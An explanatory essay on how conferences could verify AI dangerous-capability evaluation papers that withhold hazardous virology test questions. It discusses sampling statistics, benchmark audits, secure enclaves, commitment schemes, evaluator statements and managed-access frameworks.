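The virology team reports that the model answered 165 of the team's 300 questions correctly and the specialists answered 105. Without seeing the questions, a reviewer can ask who wrote them and whether other virologists answered them before seeing the key. If two virologists answered independently and agreed with the key 95% of the time, that is real evidence that the key is sound, although the reviewer has to trust the team's account.

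Reviewers can also judge whether the comparison between the model and the specialists was fair. To do so, they need to know how long the specialists had, whether they could use the internet, and whether the questions fell within their specialities. If the model could search the web and the specialists could not, part of the 20-point gap may be due to web access. Reviewers also need to know the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals and unfinished answers, since these could affect the gap too.

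Reviewers can check the statistics without seeing any hazardous material. The margin of error on the gap depends on how many questions only one side got right. From the totals, this number must be between 60, if the model got right every question that the specialists did, and 270, if the two sides never got the same question right. The 95% margin of error is therefore between about 4.5 and 10.5 percentage points. A lead of 20 points is unlikely to be due to which questions the team happened to write, as long as results on different questions are roughly independent. They might not be if one specialist answered a large share of the questions.

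The team could settle the exact margin by submitting a table of 300 numbered rows that records whether each side was right on each question but omits the questions themselves. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) recommends a similar practice for machine learning papers in general, in which authors submit their result files with the script that computes the scores, and a reviewer runs it. When five experienced reviewers tried this on two examples, the short script took about 5 minutes on average and the longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour.

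Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the result files. A table of right and wrong marks would also repeat any mistakes in the answer key. Reviewers could use it to catch a miscount, but if the team had marked a specialist's correct answer wrong, the table would still show it as wrong.

### What only the questions can show

NeurIPS tells reviewers of papers that introduce a benchmark to consider whether another team could re-run it from the paper. Nobody could re-run the virology benchmark unless its developers shared the questions. Even reviewers who do not expect to repeat the test would have trouble judging several things.

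Reviewers who cannot see the test items cannot verify that the answer key is correct, and this is the most important check they lose. A wrong answer in the key penalises anyone who knows the right one, and it may affect models and human specialists unequally. Suppose an answer came from an outdated laboratory manual. A model trained on that manual could earn a point by repeating its mistake, while a specialist with recent experience would lose one. Reviewers could not detect this from the total scores.

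A question can also be ambiguous. If it leaves out a detail of the experiment, two different answers may be defensible. High agreement among independent experts is some evidence that a question is clear, but experts who trained in similar laboratories may all fill in the missing detail the same way.

Shortcuts are clues that let a model find the right answer without the skill the question is meant to test. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the correct option might usually be the longest. Reviewers can ask the authors to report the model's score when it is given only the answer options, and that score reveals nothing hazardous. But this kind of check finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

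Overlap between the test questions and public sources affects whether the result is sound and whether the questions need to be secret. If most of the answers are in textbooks, the model may be recalling them instead of solving problems. The questions would also be less hazardous, so the team would have less reason to withhold them. Reviewers who cannot see the questions have to take the team's word on both points.

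Reviewers also can't easily judge from a description whether a test is relevant to real harm. The questions in the WMDP benchmark were public, so Ho and Berg could object that many of them resembled a science quiz. A virology question can be correct, clear and hard, and still cover something that would never hinder an attacker. Reviewers might disagree about this even if they could read all 300 questions, since few people know where real attempts fail.

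### What inspectors found in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a public benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it, and *Nature* published the study introducing it in January 2026, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It concluded that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

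The benchmark's makers responded with lower figures. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe two main rounds of auditing, each on a sample of the questions, and estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall. The figure was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the FutureHouse figure includes misleading answers, while the makers measured disagreement among experts. An expert who disagrees with the answer key may also be wrong. But even by the makers' count, experts disputed 18% of answers in the subjects closest to virology.

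A reviewer with only the written description might have suspected a problem, because Phan and colleagues disclose that the people who checked the questions had a five-minute limit, which is very short for a question meant to challenge a specialist. The reviewer could have asked for a more thorough check, but could not have worked out from the time limit whether 3% or 30% of the answers were wrong.

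Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question's wording, answer and explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times to reveal consistent disagreement with the answer key, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections for the questions that looked repairable, and 1,143 passed after revision. The remaining 689 were still uncertain.

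The 73% figure includes some revised questions whose only flaw was in the explanation, which does not affect scores. It also includes questions marked "uncertain", often because the auditors lacked the expertise to decide. It therefore does not measure how much of the benchmark was faulty. The breakdown by subject is more useful. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, more than 92% had sound wording, but 38.2% had an invalid answer. In one chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses made the problem impossible to solve as written. Reviewers are unlikely to detect errors like these from a description of how the authors wrote the questions.

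Zhai and colleagues also tested how much the corrections changed the results. The scores of the seven models in their results table rose by between 8 and 12 percentage points, but their order stayed the same, except that the corrections broke one tie. The gap between any two models changed by less than 4 points. The mistakes had lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so the benchmark was much better at ranking models than at measuring their ability.

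There are two reasons to be cautious about that comparison. The auditors used AI models to help find and repair questions, so some of the rise in the models' scores may come from the method. They also work at Alibaba and tested one of the company's own models. A comparison between two AI models may also be more robust than one between a model and human specialists, because models learn from much the same texts and may make the same mistakes, while a virologist's mistakes are probably different.

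### Do reviewers open the material they receive?

Access to the test items helps only if reviewers look at them. The largest survey of reviewers' habits, reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), concerns code at NeurIPS in 2019. Reviewers said 5,298 times that authors had provided code. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). When there was no code, reviewers said 3,881 times that they wished they had it.

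In an ICML survey the same year, only 18.3% of participating reviewers had been able to look at code and had found it useful, according to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023). That percentage is low partly because most ICML submissions had no code.

More recent evidence is thinner. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked back at 74 submissions they had handled as area chairs. Authors had supplied code with 16, but only 2 of the 48 reviews (4%) of those 16 submissions mentioned it. Some reviewers may have read the code without commenting on it, and 74 papers is a small sample.

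Datasets seem to get more attention than code, at least on a track devoted to them. In the 2025 survey of the NeurIPS dataset track, 11% of respondents said they had judged the submission from the paper alone. But opening a dataset is much easier than checking it. A reviewer can confirm within a minute that a file contains 300 questions and answers without knowing whether the answers are right.

AI could do some of this checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code. One wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find the problem the AI had found. These individual remarks do not show how often human reviewers open code. At least one scientist used another AI tool to check whether the AI reviewer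 was right, and another scientist admitted not going through the code at all.

Using AI reviewers for hazardous questions would create its own problems. The NeurIPS dataset track bans reviewers from using them, and a team that fears misuse may not want its questions sent to an outside company's model. A model could also judge a test poorly if that model, or a closely related one, had been evaluated on it.

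### What a sample of 30 questions would prove

Suppose the virology team will show reviewers only 30 of its 300 questions, chosen at random by the conference, and the reviewers find nothing wrong with them. Some of the other 270 could still have a mistake in the question or answer key that affects the score. A large number of such mistakes is unlikely, because the sample would probably have included at least one.

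If *D* of the 300 questions are defective, the chance that the first question drawn is sound is (300 − *D*)/300. If it is, 299 questions remain, so the chance for the second is (299 − *D*)/299. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives the chance of a clean sample:

(300 − *D*)/300 × (299 − *D*)/299 × … × (271 − *D*)/271

This formula gives the probability of drawing no defects under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. The chance of a clean sample is 5.1% with 27 defective questions and 4.5% with 28. At the conventional 5% level, the reviewers can therefore rule out 28 or more defects, but not 27 (9% of the benchmark) or fewer.

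In the worst case, a defect is a wrong key on a question where the model matched the key and the specialists gave the correct answer. Correcting the key then takes one correct answer from the model and gives one to the specialists, which reduces the model's lead by two questions. If all 27 defects were like this, the lead would shrink by 54 questions, or 18 percentage points. The model would still be narrowly ahead, with 138 correct answers (46%) to the specialists' 132 (44%).

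The same 27 corrections could reverse a smaller lead. If the model had got 150 questions right and the specialists 120, the model would lead by 10 points. After the corrections, the model would have 123 and the specialists 147, putting the specialists 8 points ahead. To rule out a reversal of a 10-point lead in this way, reviewers would need to read 54 questions and find no defects.

The worst case is very pessimistic because it requires every hidden defect to favour the model and the specialists to be right each time. If the team deleted the 27 questions instead of correcting them, the 20-point lead would shrink to 12 points and the 10-point lead to about 1. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam changed models' scores far more than the gaps between models.

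The calculation holds only if the conference draws the sample, since authors could otherwise choose their 30 best questions. The authors must also have fixed the questions, the answer key and the recorded answers before the draw, or they could repair only the sampled questions.

The hardest assumption to meet is that reviewers recognise every defect they encounter. If they had only a 50% chance of noticing each one, a clean report would be compatible with about 55 defective questions (18%), enough to reverse the 20-point lead in the worst case. Finding even one defect would also weaken the guarantee, because the sample would then be compatible with up to 42 defective questions (14%), which could move the gap by as much as 28 points.

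Checking a sample is much better for detecting a bad benchmark than for certifying a nearly perfect one. If 18% of the virology answers were wrong, the same share that experts disputed in the biology, chemistry and health questions of Humanity's Last Exam, 54 of the 300 questions would be defective. A competent reviewer who checked 30 at random would then find no defective ones only about 0.2% of the time. The check is also practical, since three reviewers spending 20 minutes per question could split the 30 questions and each finish in under three and a half hours.

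However, the calculation covers only errors that affect the scoring. A benchmark of 300 correct questions copied from textbooks would pass. While reviewers had the 30 questions, they could search for public sources and consider whether the answers would help someone do harm, but they would still have to rely on the paper to judge the elicitation methods and the treatment of the specialists.

### The case for refusing such papers

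A conference might refuse to publish any result that nobody outside the team can inspect. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that machine learning has its standards backwards, because researchers can usually repeat an ordinary image recognition experiment but often cannot check a claim that a powerful AI model is safe to release, where a mistake could do far more harm.

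Authors would not have to publish dangerous material. They could show it in confidence to qualified outsiders. If even that were impossible, they could mention the result as background, but not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold or ready for release. A paper whose main contribution depended on such evidence would not belong at NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

Part of the case against accepting papers with withheld test items is that governments and companies may give more weight to a finding because a respected conference has accepted it. Few of them will read the methods section closely enough to notice that no reviewer saw the evidence. If the conference cannot check the result, accepting the paper gives the authors credibility they have not earned.

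FutureHouse and Zhai et al. found mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam after its release because its questions were public. Outside researchers may never be able to check a withheld benchmark this way, so an error that reviewers miss could go uncorrected for as long as people cite the paper. Reviewers therefore have more reason to check the questions of a withheld benchmark than those of a public one.

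One objection to strict rules is that companies will avoid peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because they want its legitimacy. They add that if a company cannot show its evidence even to a confidential panel, that is useful information about the claim. The second point is fair, but the first seems too optimistic for this subject. Companies already report most of their tests for dangerous capabilities without peer review, and several used ABC-Bench before any conference had accepted it.

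The proposal's scope is also unclear. Vishwarupe and colleagues exempt a plain test score if the authors do not use it to argue for a decision about the model. But they also include any paper that reports an evaluation of whether AI helps with biological weapons, whatever its main finding. The virology paper, which reports only that a model outperformed specialists, could be either exempt or covered.

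### The case for accepting them

The best argument for accepting these papers is that reviewers can find important mistakes from the methods and results alone. Anyone could have noticed the missing scores in ABC-Bench's results, or the impossible percentages in the paper on the B3 trial, without seeing a dangerous prompt. If conferences refuse such papers, the authors can still post them online, where nobody is obliged to look for errors.

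Reviewers can also learn a lot from a good written account. Pineau and colleagues cite the researcher Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers, working from the papers and not the authors' code, and succeeded for 63.5% of them. His success rate was 85% when the authors helped and only 4% when they did not reply, although authors with sound results may have been more willing to help. This suggests that reviewers should take every chance to question authors. But the comparison with withheld benchmarks is imperfect, because a reader can rebuild an algorithm from a description but not 300 specific questions.

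Supporters of acceptance can also point out that if fewer than half of reviewers look at code when they have it, results will often go unchecked even under a rule that requires access. They can argue that it would be unfair to reject the virology team for withholding questions that the reviewers might never have read.

Authors who must hand over their files still have a reason to be careful even if nobody opens them, because they know somebody might. If reviewers rarely check material, a conference could ask one reviewer on each paper to do so, as Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest for result files.

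The case for accepting a paper is strongest when its main contribution is a method, such as a better way to compare models with human specialists, because reviewers can judge most of that from the text. The case is weaker when the main contribution is a score, and weakest when the paper concludes that a model is safe, because other people may then take fewer precautions. Hicsonmez and colleagues would let authors withhold material for a good reason, but accept that reviewers may give less weight to experiments on private data. For the virology team, a clean random sample of 30 questions would largely answer the objection that nobody outside the team had inspected the result.

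### Who is qualified to check?

All of this depends on the conference finding suitable reviewers. A machine learning researcher can tell whether the team tested the model fairly and calculated the scores correctly, but probably could not spot a wrong answer about growing a virus. A virologist could, but might not ask whether the model had trained on the questions.

A virologist and a machine learning researcher could divide the work of reviewing, but some problems require both kinds of knowledge. The virologist might notice that the wrong options in a multiple-choice question are biologically absurd but think this harmless, because a specialist would never need to guess. The machine learning researcher would know that models can exploit such clues, but would not recognise the options as absurd. They would have to discuss individual questions, which they cannot do if only one is allowed to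 see them.

One virologist may not be enough to review a random sample of 30 questions, because the sample could cover several viruses and laboratory techniques, and even specialists in the same area disagree. In the audit by Phan and colleagues, the share of disputed answers in biology, chemistry and health depended heavily on whether one dissenter was enough to count an answer as disputed. At least two experts should therefore examine any question that a reviewer thinks is wrong, and the authors should have a chance to defend their answer.

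NeurIPS tells reviewers to inform their area chair immediately if they feel unqualified to review a paper, and some assignments change during the first week. This can bring in a better-qualified reviewer, but not if nobody in the conference's pool knows virology, or if the assigned reviewers don't realise how much they are missing.

People who understand both AI evaluation and biological weapons are especially scarce, and many have ties to the companies or organisations whose work they would review. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge both problems. For confidential reviews, they would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years or had recently received funding from those authors' organisation. Industry researchers could advise when no one else had the expertise, but could not vote.

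Such rules make reviews more independent but further shrink the pool of reviewers. Building a benchmark can involve many of the available experts, as SecureBio's virology test did with its 68 contributors. Those contributors could not independently review their own benchmark, though they would be well qualified to review a similar one. The virology team could tell the conference early which specialities its questions cover and which experts had worked on them, so that the organisers could start looking for the few who had not.

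## How could reviewers check material that cannot be published?

A conference could let one or two vetted experts read the virology team's questions, or have an outside organisation rerun the test and report the score. The experts could find mistakes in the answer key but could not tell whether the model got 165 questions right. A rerun could confirm the score but would repeat any mistakes in the key. A venue should therefore decide which claim it most needs to check before choosing a method.

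| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | What it can check | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designated reviewer | One or two vetted experts | The answer key, the wording and the hazard | Not in the written rules of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR |
| Secure environment | Approved readers, or only a computer program | The questions, or the score | Trials outside peer review |
| Custodian | The custodian's staff | The score | Some benchmark owners, but not as part of conference review |
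| Evaluator's statement | The evaluator | Whatever the evaluator examined | AI companies' risk reports |
| Tiered access after publication | Approved applicants | Anything in the files, but only after acceptance | *Science* and one *Frontiers* journal |

### A designated reviewer under a confidentiality agreement

An area chair could invite two virologists to read a random sample of 30 questions with the answer key. The virologists would tell the other reviewers how many answers they doubted and how serious the problems were, without quoting any questions. They should sign their confidentiality agreement with the conference rather than with the authors, so that the authors never learn their names.

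At 20 minutes per question, each virologist would spend 10 hours on the sample. Reading all 300 questions would take 100 hours, which is too much to ask of a volunteer, so the conference might have to pay for a full check.

An agreement cannot prevent a leak, but it gives the conference grounds to act after one. Having only two readers also makes the source of a leak easier to find. The other reviewers have to trust the virologists' judgement, because they cannot see a disputed question themselves.

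NeurIPS already lets area chairs invite outside experts through OpenReview, so it would mainly need to add a standard agreement and a safer way to deliver the files. The artifact committee at USENIX Security has a similar role, but only after the conference has conditionally accepted a paper.

### Secure environments

Files on a reviewer's laptop can be stolen or end up in a backup. A conference could instead let the virologists read the questions on a remote computer that blocks downloads and records what each person opens, although a dishonest reader could still photograph the screen. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a similar system for the most hazardous pathogen data.

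If reviewers only need to check the score, a secure enclave can run the test without showing the questions to anyone new. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The benchmark's owner and the model's owner each check this fingerprint, then upload their material separately. The software runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on.

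*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which Google did not see the prompts and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, did not see the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The prompts, which no model had processed before, came from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark, and covered subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts and graded the responses. The researchers ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute.

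AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave. Some of Google's code was also proprietary, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all of that code. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them.

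An enclave adds little computing time. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, a small language model, and found that a protected chip took about 1% longer per question than an unprotected one. They also tried a purely cryptographic method, which does not require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer, but it took about 230 times as long. At that rate, the virology team's 300 questions would take about an hour, and the two computers would exchange nearly 12 terabytes of data. A current model would need far more time and data.

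People's time is the larger burden. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. A conference could hardly arrange both from scratch for one paper, but it could use an enclave that a model developer and an outside evaluator had already set up.

### A custodian who returns only scores

A custodian can keep the questions, run the test on request and report the results. In *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, the researchers are the custodians of their own private test set. They run it on other people's models and publish only overall scores. For each run, they fix the version of the dataset, the prompts and the grading model, so outsiders know which scores are comparable.

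The custodians will not test a model unless its provider can adequately guarantee that it won't retain the questions or will restrict their use, because testing a closed model over the internet means sending the provider every question. For a virology benchmark, the guarantee would have to rule out misuse by the provider's staff as well as use in training. An enclave would reduce the need to rely on that guarantee.

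Authors who keep custody of their own withheld data cannot provide an independent check of their paper. If another organisation ran the virology test, it could catch a miscount or an undisclosed change to the prompts. Repeating the specialists' half of the comparison would be expensive, so reviewers would still depend on the team's records for the score of 105.

The model might not score exactly 165 again, because models often answer the same question differently on different runs. If it had a 55% chance of answering each question correctly, the scores from two runs would be within about 24 points of each other 95% of the time. Real models usually vary less, since they reliably get some questions right and others wrong. The conference should set an acceptable range before the rerun. A score of 160 would support the paper, while a score of 110 would suggest that something had gone wrong.

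### What authors must disclose under STREAM

A venue that cannot arrange its own check could accept a signed statement from an independent evaluator who has seen the withheld material. McCaslin and colleagues included this option in STREAM, their reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. They wrote STREAM for AI companies' model reports, but researchers could also use it for a benchmark paper.

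STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the following information:

- what capability and threat the test concerns, what scores would be worrying, and an example question with an answer
- how many questions there are, who wrote the answer key, who checked it and how the authors graded the responses
- which version of the model the authors tested, which safeguards were active and what elicitation methods they used
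- the model's typical or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs and any results under different conditions
- who the human participants were, how the authors recruited them, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's
- what the authors conclude, what would prove them wrong, what they expect next and whether anyone disagreed about the results

Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of tests. If the virology questions are multiple-choice, the team can skip the six criteria about human and automated graders. It can also skip the two for tests without a human comparison, which leaves 20.

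Each criterion is worth one point, with half a point for meeting only the minimum. For example, the team would earn half a point for printing one question with an answer, even if it redacted major parts. To earn the full point, it would also have to say whether the question was typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat.

Under STREAM, authors lose no points for omitting hazardous or proprietary details if they confirm in the report that an independent party saw those details, and that party provides a statement about them. The same applies to elicitation methods that could help people get around a model's safeguards. But authors cannot earn points by referring readers to another document, because STREAM counts only what is in the report.

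STREAM measures how completely authors report an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a seriously flawed evaluation can still comply with it. The virology team could earn full marks for explaining exactly who wrote and checked the answer key, even if many of the answers were wrong.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, gives similar but more general advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It tells evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and procedures, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or make the evaluation less valid.

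### What can an evaluator's statement certify?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written several statements about evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in which METR discussed the redactions, whether the evidence was adequate and how rigorous the analysis was.

These statements can be critical. In a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) said that, based on Anthropic's original evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development. It accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests.

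METR also tells readers how much its conclusions depend on secret material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to identify every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI developers, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. A conference could ask for the same assurance.

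A useful statement about the virology benchmark would describe what the evaluator did, for example, "Two virologists answered 50 randomly chosen questions before seeing the key, and disagreed with it on three." Reviewers can't assess a check reported only as "We examined the benchmark and consider it sound." The conference should also approve the evaluator, because authors might otherwise choose a lenient one.

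Evaluators can certify only what their access lets them check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four outside groups. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

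An evaluator working under such terms might be able to confirm which version of a model the virology team had tested and whether its safeguards were on. It could not vouch for the answer key unless the team also shared the questions and the evaluator had virologists to read them. If the developer redacted part of the statement, readers would have to rely on the evaluator's word that the missing part was unimportant.

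### How a commitment scheme works

If reviewers see only a sample of the questions, the authors could quietly correct those questions before handing them over. A commitment scheme prevents this by locking in every question in advance. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to create two files with the same string.

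The virology team and the conference would follow these steps:

1. The team makes a separate file for each of the 300 questions, containing the question, the correct answer and the responses of the model and the specialist.
2. It generates a long random number, called a salt, for each file and calculates the fingerprint of the salt and the file together.
3. It submits the 300 fingerprints with the paper but keeps the files and salts secret.
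4. After the deadline, the conference chooses 30 of the 300 files at random.
5. The team sends those files and their salts to the approved reviewers.
6. The reviewers recalculate the 30 fingerprints and compare them with the list. They count a missing or mismatched file as a failure.

The salt stops people from testing guesses. If the team had fingerprinted only the letter of each correct answer in a multiple-choice test, without salts, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of A, B, C and D and read off the answer key. A full question is much harder to guess, but someone with a leaked draft could still use its fingerprint to confirm that the question was in the test. With a 32-byte salt, that person would also have to guess one of about 10<sup>77</sup> possible numbers. Each file needs its own salt, or the reviewers could use the salt they received to test guesses about the other 270 files.

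Cryptographers say a good commitment is both hiding and binding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a hiding commitment as one that leaks nothing about its contents, and a binding commitment as one that nobody can feasibly open to reveal something different.

A matching fingerprint proves that the team has not changed a file since it submitted the list of fingerprints, but reviewers must still read the questions to check that they are good and their answers are correct. Even if reviewers found no defects in a random sample of 30, as many as 27 of the 300 questions could be defective, at 95% confidence.

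The scheme also cannot show that the team submitted every question it wrote. The team could have written 400 and left out 100 on which the model did badly. Rajore and colleagues point out that a benchmark's owner could also show auditors a good dataset and test models on a poor one. They suggest that an enclave could check the questions against the fingerprints before running the test.

### Who should draw the sample?

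Authors could defeat the scheme by drawing samples in secret until they found one they liked. If 28 of the 300 questions were defective, a random sample of 30 would have a 4.5% chance of containing none of them. With 20 secret draws, the chance of getting at least one clean sample would be about 60%.

A conference can prevent this by drawing the sample itself, and only once. But if it rejects the paper, the team may submit to another venue. If five venues each drew their own 30 questions, their reviewers would see an average of about 123 different questions in total. The later venues could reuse the first sample, since the fingerprints would reveal any change to those questions, but they would need proof that the first draw was random.

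*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol designed to provide that proof. The team would register its fingerprints with several independent servers. A random number generated after registration would then determine the sample. This number would come from a public network that produces a new one every three seconds. The servers sign receipts that anyone can use to check the draw. Nobody can rig the draw unless all the required servers are dishonest or enough members of the random-number network collude.

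The venue and the authors also agree on a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one set of fingerprints under that name. If the authors draw a bad sample, they could still blame a faulty server and start again under another name. To catch this, the venue has to query the servers directly to see what the authors have registered.

The protocol needs very little computing power. Karamuk and colleagues created commitments for 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds on a laptop. They have tested the protocol on local servers and plan to use it for a video benchmark, but have not yet reported results from the benchmark. A conference with trusted organisers could do without the protocol. For hazardous questions, the public could use the receipts to confirm that the draw was fair, but only approved reviewers could check the revealed files.

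### Hashmarks and later proposals

In an earlier proposal, *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) suggested publishing sensitive questions in plain text but only hashes of the answers. Anyone could hash a model's answer and check whether it matched, but people who did not know the answer could not simply read it.

Bricman used each question as the salt for its own answer, which prevents an attacker from calculating one list of hashes in advance and using it against every question. The salt does not stop an attacker from guessing the answer, because the question is public. Bricman therefore proposed a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. An attacker could still solve a four-option question in about four minutes, or try 1,000 chemical names in about 17 hours. An AI model could speed this up by suggesting the most likely names first.

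The method also requires short, exact answers, because changing a single character changes the hash. It could work for the standard name of a chemical but not for a paragraph of advice about a failed experiment. To use it, the virology team would also have to publish its hazardous questions.

Bricman's method for checking the answer key is still useful. Experts answer one another's questions and submit only hashed answers, and an auditor discards any question on which the hashes disagree, without needing to see a correct answer. A conference could adapt this by asking its virologists to answer the sampled questions before seeing the key.

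Later proposals, including TRUCE and NoCherry, hide the questions as well. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that outsiders can verify the scores AI companies report. This work mainly addresses contamination and cheating. Rajore and colleagues say their sampling method is suitable only if the benchmark's owner will reveal the sampled questions to an auditor. If the questions are hazardous, someone must first decide which auditors can safely see them.

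### How could a venue verify users?

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a way to make that decision. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework covers AI tools, not test questions, but a venue could use the same checks for both. The framework adds checks as the risk rises.

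| Risk level | Who can get the full tool | Additional checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | None |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | An email or phone check, and a link to a relevant institution or group |
| 3. Medium | The same users, if they have a reason for access | A call or government identification, and evidence of belonging to the scientific community |
| 4. High | The same users, if they have a specific project that needs the tool | Project plans, with evidence such as a grant or confirmation from a colleague |

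Above the lowest level, people who use a tool only through an online interface face the checks for one level down, because the host can monitor them and keep control of the tool. Similarly, the virology team could require less vetting for researchers who only want a model's score from a custodian than for those who want to read the questions.

Carter and Butchello want hosts to treat peer review as a legitimate reason for access whenever possible. But some of their checks could expose a reviewer. If a host phoned a reviewer's colleague to confirm that the reviewer needed the virology questions, the colleague would learn who was reviewing the paper. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) suggest that research institutions vouch for their own staff instead. An institution could also sponsor independent researchers, and it would risk losing access if it repeatedly vouched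 for people who broke the rules. A conference could ask institutions to vouch for potential reviewers months before assigning papers, so that the institutions would not know who was reviewing which paper.

The same checks could govern access after publication. The IBBIS scheme for the *Science* study already works similarly. Critics can examine the evidence, but any errors they find will be in a paper the journal has already endorsed.

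### Practical limits

Review can stay anonymous if the venue or an outside host checks reviewers' identities, but some reviewers may still refuse to be checked. One person told Carter and Butchello that scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Time is a bigger problem for conferences. In the four weeks that NeurIPS allowed for most reviews in 2026, an area chair would have had to find a virologist, verify their identity, get an agreement signed and leave at least 10 hours for reading. That is realistic only if the conference has a pool of approved experts and a standard agreement before the deadline. According to Carter and Butchello, no standard licence exists for access to biological AI tools, and several organisations said one would save them time and legal fees.

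Carter and Butchello note that export controls can apply to databases shared across borders but not made public. Showing a question privately to one foreign reviewer might therefore create a legal problem that a public dataset would not. The virology team should ask its university about this before submitting the paper.

Rules about who qualifies can also exclude good reviewers. Feldman and colleagues would bar people and organisations on several US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names some Chinese universities, so a virologist could be excluded because of their employer. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person, not just an automated system, to consider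 each applicant.

Someone must also accept liability for a leak. A volunteer reviewer might refuse to sign an agreement that could lead to a lawsuit, and a conference run largely by volunteers might not want the liability either. A small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies had similar worries about sharing biological datasets, even though it worked mostly with people it already knew.

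The files will need a custodian long after the review ends. Carter and Butchello say that even a simple registration system can be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. Conferences are poorly suited to the job because their organisers change every year. If the team used a commitment scheme, the custodian would have to preserve the salts along with the questions, because without them nobody could later check that a file matched its fingerprint.

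Researchers get little professional credit for controlled releases. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees writes that it took years to persuade them to value open-source software, and that most would still not see a controlled release as a meaningful contribution. The researcher would also have to pay to maintain it. Conferences could encourage controlled release by giving it the same formal recognition as open data, if an independent reviewer confirms that the files exist and that other researchers can access them.
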